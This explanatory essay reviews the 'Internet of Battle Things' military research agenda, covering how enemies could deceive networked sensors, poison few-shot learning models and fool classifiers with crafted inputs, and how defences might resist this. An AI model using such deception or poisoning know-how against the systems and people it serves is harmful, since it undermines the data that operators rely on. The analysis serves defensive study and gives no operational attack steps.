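# Alexander Kott's "Internet of Battle Things" and Its Risks

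## The 2016 article and how its term spread

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects with sensors, processors and network links that let them exchange data and act on it. Examples include a heating system that switches off when the last phone leaves the house and a parking space with a sensor that signals when it is free. The Internet of Battle Things (IoBT) is the military counterpart, made up of battlefield devices that sense, communicate and act together with soldiers. Three US Army scientists gave it that name in 2016. Alexander Kott and Ananthram Swami worked in the Computational and Information Sciences Directorate of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Bruce West worked in the Army Research Office, the arm of the laboratory that funds outside scientists.

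Kott, Swami and West (2016) published *The Internet of Battle Things* as a six-page article in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. They start with civilian devices, which become more useful as they get smarter and more useful still once they can exchange messages, and they expect the same of military equipment. Most of the article covers the obstacles: a network too large for people to run by hand, more information than a soldier can absorb, and an enemy inside the network, which they rank as the primary concern.

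### Two meetings in 2015

The idea came out of the Army's long-range planning. In 2013 the assistant secretary responsible for Army technology told the laboratory to draw up a research plan for the next 20 to 30 years, and the laboratory held several rounds of planning meetings. Mait, Poree and colleagues (2017), in *2015 Army Science Planning and Strategy Meeting Series*, trace the IoBT to a slogan from the 2014 round, "plug into the city", which meant that troops fighting in a town should use the infrastructure they find there for resources and data. The idea got its own meeting the next year, which Kott, Swami and West organised at the laboratory's site in Adelphi, Maryland, on 9 and 10 November 2015. The laboratory aimed for about 25 invited participants at each meeting in the series, and asked them what the technology could do for the military in 25 years, what stood in the way, and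 what research the Army should fund now.

The 2016 article is close to a record of that meeting, and much of it reappears word for word in the laboratory's own report. Kott and his co-authors credit their boldest numbers to the participants and give no derivation, so those numbers reflect what the specialists at the meeting found plausible.

Some of the wording appears even earlier, in *War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015). *War of 2050* describes a March 2015 workshop that the University of Maryland organised and the Army Research Office sponsored. More than 30 technologists, scientists, military professionals and futurists tried to picture a war in the middle of the century. They settled on four features: intelligent machines everywhere, soldiers with physical and mental enhancements, a decisive contest over information, and new ways of commanding mixed groups of people and machines.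 They expected robots ranging from insect-sized crawlers to troop transports, as well as "cyberbots", programs that run on the battlefield's computers to guard communications, filter information and route messages.

The 2016 article kept the list of jobs for these machines almost unchanged: collecting and processing information selectively, helping people make sense of it, mounting coordinated defences, and producing effects on the enemy. Intelligent machines had been one of the workshop's four themes, but the article, a year later, focused entirely on the network that joins them. It left out the enhanced soldiers, apart from a mention of wearable devices.

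### A device for every square metre

Kott and his co-authors use "thing" broadly, including sensors, munitions, weapons, vehicles, robots and wearables, "some intelligent and some only marginally so". They leave open whether people are things too, but stress that people are influential elements of the network. The system will have to detect and predict the behaviour and intentions of friendly soldiers, enemies and neutral civilians.

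The 2016 article says that the IoBT is already becoming real in some ways, and that in 20 to 30 years, between 2036 and 2046, it is "likely to become a dominant presence in warfare". The same sentence appears in the laboratory's report on the 2015 meeting, but the main text there says that the IoBT *will be* dominant, while the appendix keeps "likely".

The article reports that participants at Adelphi suggested a million things per square kilometre, or one device per square metre, as "not an unreasonable target for exploration". This is a density that researchers should design their methods to handle, not a prediction for any particular battlefield. Even so, a future brigade (a formation of a few thousand soldiers) might have to manage several orders of magnitude more network nodes than anyone had considered in practice.

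The authors give the figure for one case, a military operation in a megacity, where the force uses networked devices and channels that it does not own. No brigade would carry that many devices itself. In a district with 25,000 residents per square kilometre, roughly the density of Manhattan, a million things would mean 40 for every resident. That is a lot, but less outlandish when the count includes meters, light fittings, phones, cars, cameras and door locks. The target therefore depends on the city's own civilian equipment, and still reflects the old slogan about plugging into the city. The article does not address the serious dispute over whether an army may or should use civilians' devices this way.

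### A network that has to run itself

Variety is as much a part of the engineering problem as size. Kott and his co-authors expect manufacturers to keep resisting common standards, partly because each wants to control its own market, and they expect soldiers' own equipment to rely on commercial products as well. An army that borrows a city's devices therefore cannot know in advance how any of them will behave, and has to keep learning this throughout the operation.

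This is why "The Internet of Battle Things" calls for a network that manages itself almost entirely without people. When a unit enters an unfamiliar neighbourhood, the network must first discover which devices are there, work out what each can do, and keep track of them as they move or fail. It must then share out radio channels among many competing devices. It also needs a policy on who communicates with whom, when, about what and for how long, and must rewrite it as the mission changes. Some messages can wait for hours, while others, such as those between a sensor and the machine it triggers, cannot wait at all. Distance adds to the difficulty. Kott and his co-authors expect that in 30 years a consumer's data will cross only a few metres of air before entering a fibre, while military data will still have to travel at least a few kilometres by radio.

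Soldiers under fire have no attention to spare for managing the network, and Kott and his coauthors assume little help from maintenance crews. They also doubt that the network can monitor every part of itself, so they call for methods that infer its overall condition from relatively few measured variables.

One advantage of large numbers is that when sensors are dense enough, nobody needs to worry about any single one. If ten sensors overlook a street corner and each works only half the time, at least one will be working 99.9% of the time, provided they fail independently. An enemy jammer breaks that condition because it silences every radio in range at once. Kott and his co-authors don't make this calculation, but they ask for theory on how much certainty a very large collection of things can give.

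"The Internet of Battle Things" proposes that if the network collapses, or if enemy action leaves it largely unavailable or untrustworthy, its automatic management should still provide "at least a 'get me home' capability", a reduced level of service that lets the operation continue. This is similar to a car's limp-home mode, which restricts engine power but lets the driver reach a garage. The article does not work out which functions should survive, or how a network that can no longer rely on its own parts would choose them.

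Kott and his colleagues call the 2016 article a research agenda. It is a list of questions that need research, with arguments for why each is hard to answer, and it contains no experiment, simulation or prototype. It ends with a disclaimer that it does not reflect the positions or views of the authors' employers.

### "Battle", "Battlefield" and the other names

The disclaimer is a little odd, given that in 2016 the employer, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, issued a call for proposals that borrowed heavily from the language of the Adelphi meeting. The call, *Internet of Battlfield Things (IOBT) Program* (the spelling is the laboratory's), offered about $1 million in total for up to three grants of nine to twelve months. Applicants could work on discovering and managing devices automatically, processing data locally so that devices need to communicate less, or handling risk in a deceptive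 environment. The laboratory wanted experimental demonstrations from every team, which the article had not offered.

The deadline was 30 September 2016, and the article appeared in the December issue of *Computer*. The laboratory was therefore using "Battlefield" before "Battle" reached print, so the change of name that later readers notice was hardly a change. Kott and his co-authors used the more unusual "Battle", but the laboratory had the money, and its term prevailed. By March 2017 researchers were describing the "Internet of battlefield things" as an emerging area, for example in *Secure and Reconfigurable Network Design for Critical Information Dissemination* (2017). That paper is a mathematical study of how military devices can pass information directly to one another while an enemy attacks them at random.

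Other names were in use before either. In *The internet of battle things*, a survey from the University of Pretoria, Kufakunesu, Myburgh and De Freitas (2025) found "Military Internet of Things" in a 2012 conference paper and in a report published two months before the Adelphi meeting by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They also list "Internet of Military Things", from a 2015 NATO panel report, and "Defence Internet of Things", from a 2017 European Defence Agency publication. They consider all these terms interchangeable. They trace the underlying idea to 1999 and to "network-centric warfare", the doctrine that forces fight better when they share information over a network. The writers they cite for it include David Alberts, who later co-wrote *War of 2050*. Kott, Swami and West therefore coined a phrase for an existing idea, but they imagined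 it on an unusually large scale and gave the enemy unusual prominence.

The term "Internet of Military Things" is still in use. The Watch (2026), a defence journal, defines it as a secure network that links sensors, platforms and decision tools in every domain of warfare, including cyberspace, and ties it to the American programme to link the command systems of all the services and of allies. This definition assumes the network is secure, an assumption Kott and his co-authors had refused to make.

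### The research alliance

In a March 2017 notice, reproduced in SAM Daily (2017), the laboratory announced a Collaborative Research Alliance, its format for long partnerships with universities and companies. It argued that commercial developers were not addressing the particular problems the Army would face in using IoT technology. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign won the contract to lead the alliance, which was named IoBT REIGN, for "Alliance for IoBT Research on Evolving Intelligent Goal-driven Networks". According to the university, the alliance received $25 million for the first five years of a possible ten. That is 25 times the budget of the call a year earlier. The other members were Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California's Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses, the University of Massachusetts, the University of Southern California, the research institute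 SRI International and the Army laboratory itself. Even in writing about the alliance, *Next-generation Internet of Battle Things (IoBT)* (Gudeman, 2017) uses both versions of the term, with "Battle" in the headline and "Battlefield" in the first sentence.

The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017) divides the work into three areas. One adopts nearly all of the 2016 article's network-management agenda: how to discover devices and data, combine them for a given goal and adapt the combination. Another concerns machines that act in real time and can optimise, repair and protect themselves. The third is the analysis of data spread over many unsynchronised devices.

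The proposal to use other people's devices also remained. According to the university's announcement, the system should make appropriate use of blue networks (secure and military-owned), gray networks (often civilian, of uncertain trustworthiness) and red networks (the adversary's).

In November 2022 the Army extended the contract by five years and up to $25.5 million. In *IoBT REIGN Alliance receives 5-year extension worth up to $25.5M*, Applequist (2022) names five members: Illinois, Los Angeles, Massachusetts, Southern California and SRI International. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley are no longer on the list. Tarek Abdelzaher, the Illinois computer scientist who leads the alliance, told her that future battlefields would hold hundreds of collaborating devices, "if not thousands or tens of thousands", and that the team had to make sure its small-scale methods still worked with that many.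 At the density the Adelphi participants suggested, one square kilometre would hold ten to a hundred times his upper figure.

Applequist reports that the alliance made "various intelligent computations" more efficient by orders of magnitude in its first five years. She does not say which computations or give a baseline, so outsiders will find the claim hard to evaluate.

Under its contract, the alliance should still be at work in 2026, since the extension runs to about the end of 2027. The University of Illinois's website for alliance members lists a plan for years 8 and 9, a kick-off meeting in October 2024 and a "boot camp" on 18 and 19 March 2025, the latest dated event there. An unofficial, undated copy of the laboratory's list of alliances, *Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)*, shows the IoBT alliance separately from the completed ones. This evidence is limited, but all of it suggests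 that the alliance is still active.

### What researchers now mean by the term

The Pretoria survey gives the best picture of ordinary usage. Kufakunesu and her co-authors searched the main engineering databases for five of the rival names and kept peer-reviewed work from the past decade on military communications. The US Army Research Office, where Bruce West used to work, paid for the study, so some of the term's spread has followed Army grants.

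They define a thing more narrowly than the 2016 article did, as a physical object with an internet connection that can collect, process and transmit data in real time. Drones, cameras, soldiers' wearables and fire-and-forget missiles all qualify. In their view, the military version differs from the civilian one because it serves a goal. A civilian network is meant to treat its users fairly, but a battlefield network may deprive most of its devices of resources if the mission requires it.

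The survey sorts the communication problems into interoperability (getting different kinds of devices to work together), power and energy, security, and network resilience. The emphasis on energy is new, since the 2016 article mentions power supplies mainly as a target for the enemy. Engineers who tried to build such networks found that batteries ran out, and a good part of the survey covers solar panels, energy harvesting and routing messages in ways that use less power.

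The review by Kufakunesu and colleagues is also one of the few sources of numerical results. One study they cover put small machine-learning programs on microcontrollers along a border fence to distinguish intruders from wind. The system detected intrusions with 95.4% accuracy, and with 99.29% in controlled tests. It also withstood electromagnetic pulses that would disable ordinary sensors, but the researchers tested it only on simple intrusions and mid-strength pulses. Another project, SpecForce, protected 25 radio-spectrum sensors built around inexpensive Raspberry Pi computers by learning each device's normal behaviour and flagging jamming, spoofing and eavesdropping. Kufakunesu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown SpecForce works with many more devices, a criticism they repeat throughout the review. Other schemes exist only in simulation, and the reviewers call for field experiments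 with military staff.

The term is also now used more loosely. One list of "notable existing IoBT systems" includes the research alliance itself, a Pentagon project on keeping communications alive under attack, and Broadsword Spine, a garment whose conductive fabric carries power and data between a soldier's devices. The garment is a sensible product for a platoon or a company, but it is far from a network of a million self-organising things.

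Researchers from Imperial College London, the Royal Air Force and the British defence ministry's science laboratory have applied the term to alliances between countries. *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* (Gkelias, Baker and colleagues, 2025) changes the name again but keeps the abbreviation. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object or system, kept up to date with live data so that planners can test plans on the copy first. The paper's example is a NATO operation that combines American sensor networks, British drone swarms and German ground robots, each with twins in its own format.

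They propose three layers of control. Each country runs a controller with a register of its twins, what they can do and what data they need. A central controller picks a combination of twins for each mission, translates between formats and settles conflicts between national rules on sharing. A separate controller for each mission then manages the twins during the operation. Twins also use computing power and bandwidth that the real devices need, so the researchers borrow a scheme from their earlier work for dividing resources into "slices". A global controller requests capacity from each country's network. It receives only totals, not the network's internal layout, and each country can refuse. If all agree, the mission gets its own slice until it ends.

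This closely resembles the self-organising network of 2016, but it is much more detailed and addresses an easier case. The devices belong to allies who have agreed to share them, whereas Kott and his co-authors imagined a city full of strangers' equipment. Like the 2016 network, it is only a design. Gkelias and colleagues report no experiments, and they warn that software trained on digital twins may perform badly on real equipment.

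The newest work uses language models to translate orders into actions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that accepts commands such as "Send a drone to monitor the north gate". Software first looks up the relevant rules and the latest data on the devices' locations and battery levels. A language model drafts a decision from the order and that material, and a separate model, the "JudgeLLM", is also involved before the system acts. The system takes orders in plain English, whereas Kott and his co-authors thought in 2016 that soldiers' information needs would have to be expressed in a formal, machine-readable language that had yet to be invented.

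## Deception and attack inside the network

A system that sends a drone to the north gate relies on its devices' reports of their positions and battery levels. Civilian networks do too, but most of their failures are accidental, such as a flat battery or a bad software update. An enemy looks for weaknesses the defenders have overlooked. Kott and colleagues therefore consider the battle "against a determined and lethal enemy" the biggest difference between the IoBT and the civilian IoT. They expect attackers to become the network's "uninvited part-owners", so soldiers will have to use it while attackers are inside.

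The Army Science Board's *The Military Benefits and Risks of the Internet of Things* (2019), a study by outside advisers to the Secretary of the Army, compares a connected private car with a connected Army vehicle. The board treats risk as depending on a system's flaws, how cheaply an attacker can exploit them, the damage that follows, and the attacker's motivation. The two vehicles have much the same flaws, and the same attacks work on both. The board rates the private driver's risk as low to medium because criminals have no obvious way to make money from such attacks. It rates the Army vehicle's risk as high once a conflict is under way, because an enemy may find hacking an attractive alternative to shooting. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they imply that a device can be safe for years and become dangerous when a war starts, even if the device itself hasn't changed.

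### Attacks on devices, information and people

Kott and his co-authors describe attacks at three levels. At the physical level, the enemy destroys devices with gunfire, directed energy or electronic attack. It also jams radio channels, cuts fibre-optic cables and deprives the network of power.

At the level of information, the enemy eavesdrops, plants malware, corrupts messages between devices and adds rogue devices. It can also deceive a sensor without hacking it, for example by putting a plywood tank in front of a camera that is working properly.

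The Army Science Board found that commercial devices were badly prepared for deception and attack. Sensor data typically carried no cryptographic signature, a code that reveals whether anyone has altered a message, and no record of where it came from or who had processed it. Network companies were working to encrypt data in the core of their networks, but at the edge, for example inside a vehicle, data usually travelled unencrypted. The board also cited a 2014 Hewlett Packard test that found 70% of devices vulnerable. Most of these were household items such as televisions, thermostats and door locks, the kind of equipment an army would borrow in a city. The figures are old, but the board concluded at the time that commercial IoT did not provide enough security for critical Army missions.

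Its remedies include encrypting data before they leave the sensor, signing every reading and every piece of software, and tracking each reading through the system. These would stop much tampering but would not help with the plywood tank, because a signature proves only that a reading has not been altered since it left the sensor.

The remaining level, "perhaps most importantly" in the words of Kott and colleagues, is the minds of the soldiers. They consider people the part of the network most susceptible to deception, especially deception that exploits cognitive and cultural biases. American doctrine for deceiving others also targets people. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), the target is normally a commander who can make a particular decision, and the enemy's sensors are a channel for reaching that commander. An older Army manual, *FM 90-2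 Chapter 1*, reports that in 110 of 131 historical deceptions, the deceivers built on something their target already believed.

Kott and colleagues also point out that soldiers will make poorer use of the network if they merely suspect that its information is false or that the enemy controls some of it. An enemy could therefore gain from a rumour of an intrusion that never happened. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual gives an example of misplaced suspicion from early in the Second World War. A German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium with officers carrying secret plans for the attack on Holland and Belgium. The Belgian authorities obtained the papers but dismissed them as a trick because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless.

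The Army Science Board found a milder case in the Army itself, which had asked for some connected features to be removed or disabled in trucks it bought. The board attributed this to a fear of connected devices and thought the Army was losing useful maintenance data. The fear had some basis, given the board's own findings about commercial security.

### Six proposed defences

Kott and colleagues propose several ways to fight back, most of which depend on large numbers of devices. They describe each in only a few sentences.

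The simplest defense is "disposable" security, in which defenders disconnect any device they suspect the enemy has compromised and carry on with the others. This suits a force that has borrowed thousands of devices and can spare a few hundred. But the defenders need to suspect the right devices, and an enemy who can make healthy ones look compromised could get the defenders to dismantle their own network.

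Kott, by then an independent consultant, returned to this idea eight years later. *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (Kott, Dubynskyi et al., 2024) describes the attack on the satellite company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian ground forces began to enter Ukraine, Russian military intelligence hackers attacked the company's network. They reached the part that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the memory of thousands of them. Instead of bringing in the many thousands of replacements needed to restore the service, Ukrainian officials switched to Starlink, and the first terminals arrived four days after the attack. Discarding worked here, but the Ukrainians discarded a whole supplier after an obvious attack. A sensor that keeps working while sending false data is harder to detect.

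Defenders can also plant misleading data in a fraction of their devices, so that an eavesdropper cannot tell true data from false. Kott and colleagues add that heavy, varied message traffic would by itself make it harder to work out the chain of command from who contacts whom. If defenders plant false data, friendly users must know which devices to disregard, and a list of those devices would be valuable to an enemy.

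Honeypots and honeynets are decoy computers and networks that attract intruders, waste their time and expose their methods. An intruder who cannot tell one real command post from nine decoys has a one-in-ten chance of picking the real one. Convincing decoys are expensive to build and keep up to date, but Kott and his co-authors think a dense network might make them cheaper. An enemy will believe in only so many decoys. According to the U.S. Army's older manual, the planners of the 1943 invasion of Sicily dropped several of their sham threats because the Germans would have found so many hard to believe.

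Kott and colleagues expect the network to rely on anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal data look like and flags unexpected patterns, unexplained changes, and the absence of expected events. They see two practical problems: continuous learning uses a lot of computing power and bandwidth, and the enemy may adapt faster than the software learns.

Defenders use fingerprinting to detect changes in the device itself, by recording how much power it draws during ordinary work and continuing to monitor the pattern. Hidden software has to run on the same processor, and a substituted component may use more or less current than the original, so either can show up in the measurements. But the device must be uncompromised when defenders take the first fingerprint. If the enemy got into a city's cameras before the army arrived, that fingerprint will already include the effects of the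 tampering.

Finally, defenders can probe the network rather than wait for signs of trouble. Kott and his co-authors use the term "stimulative intelligence" for sending physical or digital stimuli into the network and studying the responses. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) later describes a version for linked local power networks, where an attacker uses electromagnetic interference to push voltage and current sensors off their true values. The operators physically protect only the sensors at critical junctions, then deliberately disturb the system's settings. An attacker may be able to fake a plausible steady reading, but faking the right response to an unexpected change is much harder. Once the disturbance has exposed the false sensors, the operators estimate each one's error and correct for it rather than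 discard the sensor.

Power engineers have big advantages over a brigade in a foreign city because they own the equipment, know the equations that govern it and can choose which sensors to protect. Soldiers could probe their own radios and drones this way, but probably not civilian devices such as the neighbourhood's door locks.

### Teaching the network a false normal

Kott and colleagues propose anomaly detection but warn that learning normal patterns "does not work well against a well-designed deception." They call learning a dangerous double-edged sword because an enemy can first get the network to accept a pattern as normal, then hide an attack inside it.

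Suppose six trucks drive past a guarded bridge at two in the morning. The software has no record of this happening before, so it raises an alarm. A patrol stops the trucks and finds flour. The same thing happens the next night, and the next. After a few weeks the software treats the convoy as routine, and it might raise an alarm if the trucks didn't appear. On the thirtieth night they carry soldiers, who take the bridge.

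Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, makes the mistake look reasonable. After *n* convoys, all harmless, the rule puts the chance that the next one is hostile at 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in two before the first convoy and one in 31 after the twenty-ninth. The rule works if every night is a draw from the same process, as with weather or breakdowns. But here the enemy chooses the night, and will wait until the estimate is low. The guards would do better to keep searching a random one in five convoys indefinitely, which gives them a 20% chance of catching the attack however long the enemy waits.

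Every sensor in this example works, and nobody has hacked anything. The cameras all correctly report six trucks, so a hundred more cameras would only confirm that count.

Armies taught their enemies to dismiss warning signs long before there were learning machines. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from Brest past British radar. According to the U.S. Army's 2019 manual, the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day until its operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions. Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973.

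The U.S. Army's older manual cites a 1981 CIA paper in which deceivers achieved surprise in 92% of cases when they combined false alarms with other tricks, and in 67% when they used tricks without false alarms. The manual also reports 100% for 23 cases that fit the first description, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. Historians may also be more likely to record deceptions that worked. For both reasons, the figures are better evidence that adding false alarms helps deceivers than of how much it helps.

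Attackers can also fool trained models with crafted inputs, as Kott and Stump (2019) discuss in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*. The attacker looks for small changes to an image that make the model classify it differently, so that it mistakes a picture of a truck for something else even though a person still sees a truck. Kott and Stump note that researchers at first treated these demonstrations as an amusement. Later work showed that the attacks succeed in real surroundings and need no inside knowledge of the model, and that a crafted input is exceedingly hard to detect in isolation.

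They want engineers to treat each model as one part of a larger system that can check it against other models and other kinds of data. For example, if a truck's markings fool the camera, the system could still identify it by its sound and weight.

Kott and Stump also want battlefield machines to learn from very few examples, because tactics and surroundings change quickly. This makes deception easier. In conventional deep learning, each example shifts the model only slightly, but a machine that learns from five examples must give each one a lot of weight. If the enemy has planted one of the five, which Kott and Stump consider a real danger, it does more harm.

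### Is it difficult to lie consistently?

Kott and colleagues do offer one hopeful argument. The size and variety of the network may help to defeat deception, because "lying consistently is difficult", and more so when the sources of information are numerous and different. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual describes a similar idea from British scientific intelligence, which it calls Jones' dilemma after the physicist R. V. Jones. Deception generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking the facts. But according to the manual, the more of those channels the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the lie.

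An invented example shows how much that second half matters. Suppose that 100 sensors vote on whether a road is clear, and that the enemy has a 10% chance of capturing any given sensor. The enemy must capture 51 to control the result.

| How the enemy captures sensors (illustration, not field data) | Chance of a corrupted majority |
|---|---|
| Each sensor independently | about 6 in 10^25 |
| Ten brands of ten sensors, with a separate flaw in each brand | about 1 in 7,000 |
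| One flaw shared by all 100 sensors | 1 in 10 |

The enemy captures ten sensors on average in every row. If captures are independent, a corrupted majority is unlikely enough to ignore, but if all the sensors share a flaw, a hundred are no safer than one. The middle row is probably the closest to a real city. There the enemy must break at least six of the ten brands to corrupt a majority, and buying 900 more sensors of the same brands would not change the chance of that. Adding sensors helps only to the extent that the new ones fail for different reasons.

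Manufacturers' resistance to common standards makes a single attack less likely to work on every device. But different brands can still share a chip or a software library, so a network with many brands may be less protected than it appears. The Army Science Board recommended creating variety on purpose, by randomising software in ways that make attacks harder to develop without changing what the software does. It warned that some of these techniques are costly and that not all of them work.

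The damage an attacker can do also depends on how the network combines its readings. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) models sensors that settle on a weighted average, where an attacker can add any amount to a reading. With 100 equally weighted thermometers, adding 500 degrees to one reading raises the average by five. The same change would barely affect a vote or a median. If the sensors reach their average by repeatedly exchanging values with their neighbours, the attacker can corrupt the exchanges instead, and the error spreads through the network. The attacker can also inject false values occasionally, at random times.

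Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, studied how to recover the true state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, when an enemy has corrupted some of the sensors. They proved that an efficient method exists if the enemy corrupts at most *s* sensors and at least 2*s* + 1 sensors can observe each component of the system's behaviour. With 100 sensors that can each observe every component, the method works with up to 49 corrupted. The Army Research Laboratory funded part of the work.

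The proof holds even if the enemy knows everything about the system and the corrupted sensors coordinate perfectly to lie consistently. The enemy still loses because all 51 honest sensors fit the truth, while no false account can fit more than 49.

Mao and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-hard in general when each sensor observes only part of the system, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. The guarantee also assumes that the system obeys known linear equations and that uncorrupted sensors make no errors, neither of which is true on a city street. Most importantly, it requires a limit on how many sensors the enemy can corrupt, and a flaw common to all of them removes that limit.

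*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) considers an attacker who can rewrite the data from a limited number of sensors that count pedestrians. The most dangerous attack uses false counts that fit an imaginary movement of the crowd. Because the counts agree with one another, a detector that tests only for statistical irregularity misses the attack. The proposed defence compares the data with a digital twin that has to respect the physics of pedestrian flow. The study assumes that the attacker cannot alter the physical world, but an army can do so, for example by sending out a convoy every night.

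### Carrying on with the enemy inside

If defenders cannot count on keeping deception out, the network has to keep working despite it. This is the research alliance's theme in *Toward an Internet of Battlefield Things* (Abdelzaher, Ayanian and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in the same magazine as the 2016 article. Ananthram Swami is among its 24 authors. They expect the IoBT to be possibly one of the most expensive systems of its kind in the following decade, and say it differs from civilian networks in needing resilience to "a much larger spectrum of threats". That range is broader than the 2016 article's emphasis on the enemy, but it leads to much the same research.

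The alliance's summary, IoBT's *Resiliency*, describes a trade-off between performance (an accurate and timely picture of the situation) and resistance to attacks that manipulate data. A network that reports a tank only after five sensors detect it is harder to fool than one that relies on the first detection, but it reports the tank later. The alliance aims to improve this trade-off so that a commander gives up less speed for a given amount of protection.

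Ukraine is the closest thing to a wartime test. Kott and colleagues distinguish security, which keeps attackers out, from resilience, which restores service after they get in, and they attribute Russia's failure to gain much from its cyberattacks mostly to resilience. Ukraine had hundreds of separate internet and mobile providers, and the operators arranged for customers of a damaged network to roam onto the others. In March 2022 an attack cut Ukrtelecom's network capacity by 87%, and the company restored full connectivity within 15 hours. In December 2023 another attack destroyed thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, which took up to a week to recover. The Viasat attack disabled thousands of modems through one route into the management system, whereas no single attack could disable hundreds of separate companies, a contrast similar to the one in the table above.

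The explanation is plausible, but a list of cases cannot establish it. One author works for Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, and the paper acknowledges rival theories, including that Russia saved its best cyber weapons or never had very good ones. Most of the attacks it describes in detail cut off or destroyed services, which users notice at once. Its closest example to deception is the propaganda and calls to surrender that hackers put on Ukrainian websites, but few Ukrainians paid attention to them.

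## Machine autonomy and human control

Soldiers in combat have little attention to spare for their networks, whereas Ukraine's telecom companies had engineers to restore damaged ones. Kott and colleagues expect cognitive bandwidth, the amount of information a person can take in and use in a given time, to become the tightest limit on the IoBT, ahead of radio capacity. Two years later, Kott was more cautious, writing in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018) that it "may become the most severe constraint".

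Radio bandwidth was still a serious limit in 2022, when Breaking Defense reported that its scarcity would leave soldiers "hard pressed" to control several robots at once. Ted Maciuba, an Army official responsible for robotics requirements, proposed giving robots more autonomy, because a robot that processes its own data needs to send less. This would ease the radio problem, but each soldier could then take charge of more robots and would not have enough attention for them all.

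### A thousand trillion to one

The participants at the 2015 Adelphi meeting conjectured that the network should condense its data by a factor of 10^15 before it reaches a person. (The 2016 article prints the factor as "10E15", which on a calculator means 10^16, but the laboratory's report has 10^15.) That would reduce an exabyte (10^18 bytes) to a kilobyte, or about 170 words of plain text. A million video cameras recording at five megabits per second would need more than 18 days to produce an exabyte, and most devices in a city produce far less data than a camera. The factor therefore suits a summary of weeks of activity better than a warning about danger at the next street corner.

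File compression falls far short of such a factor, so the network would have to discard almost all of its data. Kott and colleagues propose a hierarchy of "information brokers", or "concierges", which are programs that combine and interpret data and deliver what each user needs. The devices first filter their own readings before sending anything, and brokers in the layers above then merge reports from many devices. If each layer cut the volume a thousandfold, five layers would reach the target.

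Each layer can also lose information. If each of five layers passes on a crucial report 90% of the time, the report reaches the soldier only 59% of the time. The soldier may never learn that it was lost, since Kott and his co-authors accept that brokers "complicate or restrict the discovery of underlying data". They count among the key risks that the network will give people information that leads to a worse result than no information. Suppose that a patrol with no data on a road would send a scout ahead. If a broker discards one faint report of digging as noise and marks the road clear, the patrol drives down it without scouting it first.

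To avoid this, brokers need information about what their users need. Mission planning and rehearsal can supply some of this, and Kott and his co-authors want the network to learn the rest during the operation. They also see a problem with standard information theory, which measures how surprising an event is by its probability across many possible runs of the same process. The theory assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that one long run has the same statistics as many parallel ones. They expect the IoBT to violate this assumption, in which case a broker would have to assess an event from the single history it has.

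### Dividing command between people and machines

Filtering information is one of several jobs that a commander might hand to a machine. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) discusses the others. In military organisations, "command and control" means setting goals, roles and rules and adjusting actions as events unfold. The table lists what Kott and Alberts expect, which they did not test by experiment.

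| Task | Machines do better because they | Machines do worse because they |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and roles | keep to stated priorities and flag inconsistent ones | need a precision that people find infuriating to supply |
| Adjusting to events | react faster and drop old decisions more easily | move too fast for people to follow |
| Gathering data | handle huge volumes and notice conflicts | miss clever deceptions and unusual sources |
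| Predicting | work through formal models exhaustively | struggle to explain their reasoning |
| Choosing a plan | compare many options without favouritism | overlook unconventional answers and office politics |
| Coordinating the action | negotiate well with other machines | negotiate badly with people and miss unstated priorities |

Some of this is dated, because Kott and Alberts had in mind software that follows formal goals and models. Language models accept vague orders, produce fluent explanations of their answers and can reproduce human biases in their training text. But those explanations may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, so the problem of trust remains.

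Kott and Alberts give reasons why people will find it hard to trust these machines. Machines have no personality that people can read intuitively, and an enemy may have tampered with what they perceive. Their speed makes them most useful when a plan is falling apart, but that is also when a soldier has the least time to check their advice. In a 2018 paper, Kott adds that the machines will understand people just as poorly. They will have to anticipate the intentions of soldiers who, under extreme stress, may not behave as they did in training.

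Kott and Alberts would give each decision to whoever is competent to make it, has the necessary information and can work with the others involved. Armies prefer to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, but that depends on trust, and Kott and Alberts leave open how trust would apply to machines. Mait and colleagues go further in a passage that is not in the 2016 article. System designers usually put a person at the top of the hierarchy, and Mait and colleagues suggest that future research may replace this with non-hierarchical arrangements, even though they consider people far better than any machine at adapting to a complicated, changing situation.

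### The cyber-defence agent

Kott has worked out one autonomous machine in much more detail than the others, a program that runs on a device and fights hostile software there. The 2018 paper starts with a sensor or vehicle whose computers the enemy has infected or may have infected.

Companies usually defend their computers from a central site. Sensors on each machine send data there, and analysts and powerful software look for malware and remove it remotely. On a battlefield, the enemy may jam that connection, or the unit may keep radio silence to avoid detection. Soldiers near the device are unlikely to have the skill or the time to help. Kott concludes that defensive software must already be on the device and able to work alone.

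The agent monitors the device and its connections, identifies malware, and destroys or weakens it. It may delete or quarantine software, or divert the malware into a honeypot. Rules of engagement limit its destructive actions, which it may take only on the computer where it resides. It hides because the malware will try to find and destroy it first. It also learns while operating because the enemy keeps changing methods.

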